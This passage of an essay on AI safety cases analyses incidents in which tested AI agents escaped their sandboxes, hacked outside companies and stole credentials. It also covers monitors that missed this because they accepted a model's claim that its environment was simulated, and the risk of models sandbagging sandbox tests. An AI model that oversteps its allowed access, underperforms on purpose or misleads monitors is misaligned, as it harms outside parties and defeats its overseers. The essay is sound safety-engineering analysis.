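A safety analyst would draw the system boundary around what the testers controlled, which includes the agents, sandboxes, package service, monitors and staff. Hugging Face and the software maintainer are outside that boundary, so in SEMA's terms the harm went from the system to its environment.

The hazard could be stated as "An agent under test can act against systems or people outside the test." The sandbox was one of the controls meant to prevent it, and when the sandbox failed at OpenAI and Anthropic, the hazard existed even before anyone suffered a loss. What happened next depended partly on the environment:

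| Tester | What created the hazard | Conditions in the environment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The package service gave agents a route out | Credentials were in public view, and Hugging Face's software had flaws | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere |
| Anthropic | Nobody had closed the internet connection | A real company shared the fictional target's name, and other companies' computers installed the malicious package | Stolen credentials and data |
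| AISI | The testers allowed internet access without limiting its use | A maintainer examined the code and refused it | None found |

AISI's result resembles a release of toxic chemicals on a day when the wind blows away from the houses, which Leveson would still count as a hazard. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. AISI also had no control over the maintainer, so it couldn't count the maintainer's caution as one of its safeguards.

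In STPA, a controller with a wrong process model can give a harmful command, which may explain the agents' actions. Anthropic's prompts gave them a wrong process model by stating that there was no internet access. This mistake weakened the agents' restraint and also their supervision, because the testers believed it too and so weren't watching for attacks on real companies.

The threat model seems better suited to finding OpenAI's indirect route, because the engineer follows each connection. The hazard analysis would probably have raised AISI's problem sooner. The agents' internet connection was deliberate, so it might not have stood out as a problem on a data-flow diagram, but an analyst who began with harm to outsiders would have asked what prevented that harm.

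### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of its models. This is a reasonable first explanation, since a person hired to test a company's security could break into the wrong company without malice if the client supplied the wrong address. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

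IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly emphasizes the warnings OpenAI missed and the gaps in its monitoring and governance. Sharing credentials widely and letting the test continue after the June alert are mistakes that security teams made long before language models existed.

Anthropic changed its assessment in September. It admitted that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

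The change is based on experiments in which Anthropic reran the models from points in the middle of the incidents, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In the reruns, it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model had stopped by itself during the original incident but continued in most reruns, so the better outcome may have been luck.

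Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

Misconfiguration only partly explains the OpenAI incident. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which no routine check of the settings would have revealed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. The tests themselves also seem to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

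The explanation fits AISI's case least well, because the network was set up as its testers intended. Some task prompts were wrong, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The reports therefore suggest that the harm required both an open connection and an agent that used it harmfully. In 112 of AISI's runs, investigators found no unsanctioned action even though the connection was open. The reports also do not show that the agents intended to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and a shop's agent could do similar damage while trying to close a complaint.

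Better monitoring would help, but a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested one of its own reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behavior. If the shop uses a second model to review refunds, it should give that model the order record as well as the support agent's explanation.

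Much of this evidence comes from the organizations that ran the tests. Wijk and colleagues had some independence, but OpenAI limited the incident's scope to July 7 to 13. Their web version gives a longer period, starting on June 26, which still leaves out the first warnings in May. Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. METR was still investigating in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

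## How should a safety case record both boundaries?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each relied on a mistaken belief about a boundary. In a safety case, engineers can write down such beliefs, with the evidence for each one, before anyone depends on them. They have to show that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, so they have to decide where the system ends.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper from the University of York, dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A nuclear plant has one main use and stays in one place, but the model in the shop's support agent may also be writing software for a bank and helping a student with French. This makes "a stated use in a stated environment" much harder to specify for a model.

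### Who can vouch for what?

The AI company controls the model's weights and training, while the shop chooses the tools, the data the agent can read and the people who can write to it. The AI company can't know that delivery notes end up in the prompt, and the shop can't inspect the training data.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers companies that develop the most capable models and explicitly excludes downstream developers who build products on them. It defines deployment as either releasing a system to users or applying it to real tasks. For the shop's agent, the AI company does the first and the shop does the second. If the AI company finishes its safety case in July and the shop connects the refund tool in October, the case can't cover that tool.

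Some safety arguments carry over from one company to another better than others. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four categories of argument that a developer could use, including that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe and that control measures are strong enough to prevent one. An argument from inability mostly still holds when another company uses the model, although a new tool can supply an ability that the model lacked. An argument from control measures applies only where somebody has installed them, so one shop's refund limit doesn't protect another shop that rents the same model.

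The same model could therefore appear in three different safety cases:

| Case | Inside the system boundary | What it could claim | What it can't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The weights, the training and any safeguards supplied with the model | Malicious text succeeded in 0.2% of attempts in a named test | That a particular shop's refunds are safe |
| The shop's support agent | The model as the shop has configured it, the runtime, tools, order database, website and staff | No refund exceeds £100, whatever the model outputs | That training left no hidden fault in the model |
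| The AI company's own use | The model, the company's tools and monitors, and its employees | An employee's agent can't delete the company's records | That the model is safe with strangers' email and another company's tools |

The shop can still learn what not to assume from a safety case that covers only the model. In a set of 2024 safety case sketches, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers couldn't rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. A shop that read this about its own model would know not to use a second copy of that model as the only check on refunds.

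AI companies also base some of their safeguards on the model's capabilities, regardless of its application. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and during development too for one with Critical capability.

The AI company could write its most complete case about its own use of the model, because it controls the training, the tools and the users. But OpenAI employees can give models access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so a model can do more damage in internal use than in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains access, alignment and system-level controls matter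 more. A claim that the model can't reach the internet may be true throughout training and become false when an employee starts using it.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* are narrower. They cover models that outsiders use, but cover internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

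### What attackers add to a safety case

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examine how security might affect a structured safety case because, as the subtitle puts it, "If it's not secure, it's not safe". Britain's National Protective Security Authority has adopted the phrase, and in its own *Security-informed safety* it calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the effect of security.

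Safety cases are often divided into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the refund limit holds". Evidence might be a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by breaking the claim into smaller ones.

Suppose the shop's developers send the refund tool 500 requests for more than £100, and it refuses them all. The safety analyst offers this as evidence that the limit holds. The security engineer then asks how somebody could make the claim false on purpose, and each answer gives the analyst another claim to support:

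| Supporting claim | What an attacker could try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the refund tool | Order a payment directly from the payment processor | The processor rejects a test request from the label computer |
| The tool refuses every amount that isn't between £0 and £100 | Request a negative amount, or one that isn't a number | Tests of each kind of value, and a developer's review of the code |
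| Neither customers nor the agent can change the limit | Edit the tool's settings | An attempt to edit them from the agent's account fails |
| The limit survives updates | Exploit a newly discovered flaw in software that the tool uses | A named developer reads security notices and repeats the tests after each update |

The 500 refusals support only part of the claim in the second row, because they don't show that the agent has no other way to pay. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds a similar gap in a published case for an AI system. That case gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

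All four supporting claims are about ordinary code and access rights rather than the model's behavior, and attackers can target that code and those rights too. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of a self-driving vehicle. Someone who sends false data to the component that sets the vehicle's speed could crash it into obstacles that its sensors had detected, even though that component uses no machine learning. In the shop, someone who changes the card number on an order record can get the refund tool to send money to the wrong card, and the card check will approve it.

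The York guidance also considers an attacker who sets off the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is dangerous. False refund claims can trigger the shop's hourly limit in much the same way, so the safety case needs a separate claim, perhaps that staff answer held refunds within a day.

More supporting claims mean more places to be wrong. If the shop is 98% sure of each of the four, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as

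4 × 2% = 8%

This assumes that the table is complete. If the engineer has overlooked a way to get around the limit, the real doubt is larger than any calculation from the table will show.

SISWG's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, finds little guidance on structuring a combined safety and security case and offers a framework for one.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

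OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28, 2026, after its agents had escaped their sandboxes. It proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

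The technical part of the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training relies on the model. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review training tasks, and graders to penalize models that exploit flaws in them. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. Developers should also track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because good behavior in a test it recognizes is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

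Containment relies mostly on things outside the model, including the sandboxes, the computers that run them and every service a model could contact during training, such as a store of saved web pages. OpenAI also wants to keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

But some of the evidence for containment comes from models. OpenAI uses partly trained models to attack its sandboxes so that its engineers can find and repair the gaps. If such a model deliberately underperformed, or was weaker than the finished model, the sandbox would look stronger than it is. People can also attack the sandbox. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (Singh, Reuters, October 23) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had restarted training on October 1.

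Monitoring relies on both boundaries. The code that stops a training run is outside the model, but detecting a reason to stop it may depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's November account gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had already begun using programs that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Those programs don't need the model to write down its plans, but their developers still have to know which internal activity is a bad sign.

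The simplest part of monitoring is a timer that stops the training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This wouldn't help if somebody acknowledged an alert but wrongly dismissed it, and in June OpenAI's staff let a test continue after looking into an alert.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing every affected run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example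 to grade another model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harm as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The shop should likewise count refused £900 requests as incidents.

### One case or several?

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's later use, inside or outside OpenAI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to dividing cases up this way. It argues that a safety case should follow a system from the start of development until it is retired, and that earlier work on AI has concentrated on the moment of release. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, focus on deployment decisions, and their case applies for a set period. The York paper draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which are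 safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design. Firing birds into an engine is one test among many, and passing it wouldn't be enough to show that the engine is safe.

OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism by including training decisions in the argument. But it keeps training separate from deployment, and according to the York paper, separate cases can hide how decisions at one stage affect another.

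The shop can't write one continuous case, because most of the model's lifecycle took place at another company. The shop is closer to RobotCorp, the imaginary company whose safety case treats the coding agent it bought as part of the environment. The best it can do is connect its case to the AI company's. For each assumption it makes about the model, the shop should look for a matching claim from the AI company that covers the same model version and a similar use. If the shop assumes that the model will pass questions about cracked kettles to staff, and the AI company has never claimed this, the shop has to test that assumption.

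### A record for the support agent

The shop doesn't need a document the size of a nuclear plant's. Its record could start with two short entries:

- **System boundary:** The model as configured, runtime, refund tool, order database, website and staff are inside. The AI company, payment processor, customers and other cardholders are outside.
- **Trust boundaries:** There are seven, as on the data-flow diagram. The refund policy relies most on those between the runtime and the refund tool and between the refund tool and the payment processor.

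Most of the record would be a table of assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Who maintains it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the £100 limit and the card check, nothing about the model | A script replaces the model and requests £900, a negative amount and the wrong card | The refund tool's developer | A new tool that can move money, or a change to the refund tool |
| The model matches at least 99% of honest complaints to the right order | Staff check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no mistake | The support manager | A new model version, new instructions or a new way for customers to write in |
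| The model passes questions about product safety to staff | Test emails about cracked kettles, frayed cables and similar faults | The support manager | A new model version, new instructions or a new type of product |
| The payment processor pays each refund only once | The contract, and a test that sends the same refund twice | The owner | A new processor or new contract terms |
| Only two managers can change the limit | Attempts to change it from every other account fail | The security engineer | A new administrator, or a change in access rights |

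The number in the second row comes from a short calculation. If the model got 1% of complaints wrong, the chance of finding no mistake in 300 would be

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

So 300 correct refunds are fairly good evidence that the error rate on ordinary complaints is below 1%, but they are little evidence of how the model handles attacks. The shop can accept that uncertainty in the second row, where a mistake costs at most £100 and the hourly limit restricts the total. In the third row, a wrong answer could injure someone, and no code would catch it. The owner may decide that the test emails aren't enough and have staff read every reply about a damaged electrical product.

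*Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the shop, this is the owner, not the developer who maintains the test. A hazard log should record each risk she accepts, such as occasionally paying £12 for an undamaged phone case, with her name beside it.

Suppose the shop now gives the agent a tool for issuing gift vouchers, which the limit in the refund tool's code doesn't cover. This reopens the first row, so the developer has to add a limit to the voucher tool and repeat the test before the agent can use it. The payment processor's row can stay closed if vouchers don't involve a card payment.

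A new model version reopens the second and third rows but not the first, so the shop needs to know when the version changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. That is too slow for a shop whose model could change overnight, and OpenAI won't revise its report when one shop adds vouchers.

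### Keeping the record from becoming paperwork

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms what its writers had already decided. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also mentions a 2008 complaint about safety cases that became "shelf-ware" after release. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, has criticized AI safety cases for their effect on how people reason and would prefer that developers concentrate on gathering evidence. A shop that has already paid for its support agent has an incentive to write that the agent is safe.

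The York paper replies that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That is true, but the shop needs a way to tell whether its own safety case is good.

The software could enforce part of the record. Each time the runtime starts, it would compare the model version and tools listed in the record with those actually connected. If they differ, staff would handle refunds until someone has updated the affected rows. The developer who adds the voucher tool then can't leave the record out of date without stopping the agent from paying refunds. An AI company might change a model without changing its name, so the runtime could also send the model the same 50 test emails every night and alert the support manager if the refund calls change.

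The tests also need testing. A developer can remove the £100 limit from a copy of the refund tool that has no working payment password, then run the usual tests. If the tests still pass, they are not evidence that the limit works.

Outsiders can test claims too, if the claims are specific enough. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first assessments complement its safety cases for training and internal use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

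- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

One recorded attempt would disprove the third claim. The fourth is harder to test because the monitors' reports won't include reasoning that the monitors missed. Apollo would have to produce examples and check whether the monitors catch them.

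Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. Thezvi considers the arrangement a good start that falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

The shop can't afford a team from Apollo, but it could pay someone to spend a day attacking the agent, using the record. If the tester gets a £900 voucher from the agent, the owner will know which row was wrong and who was responsible for keeping it correct.
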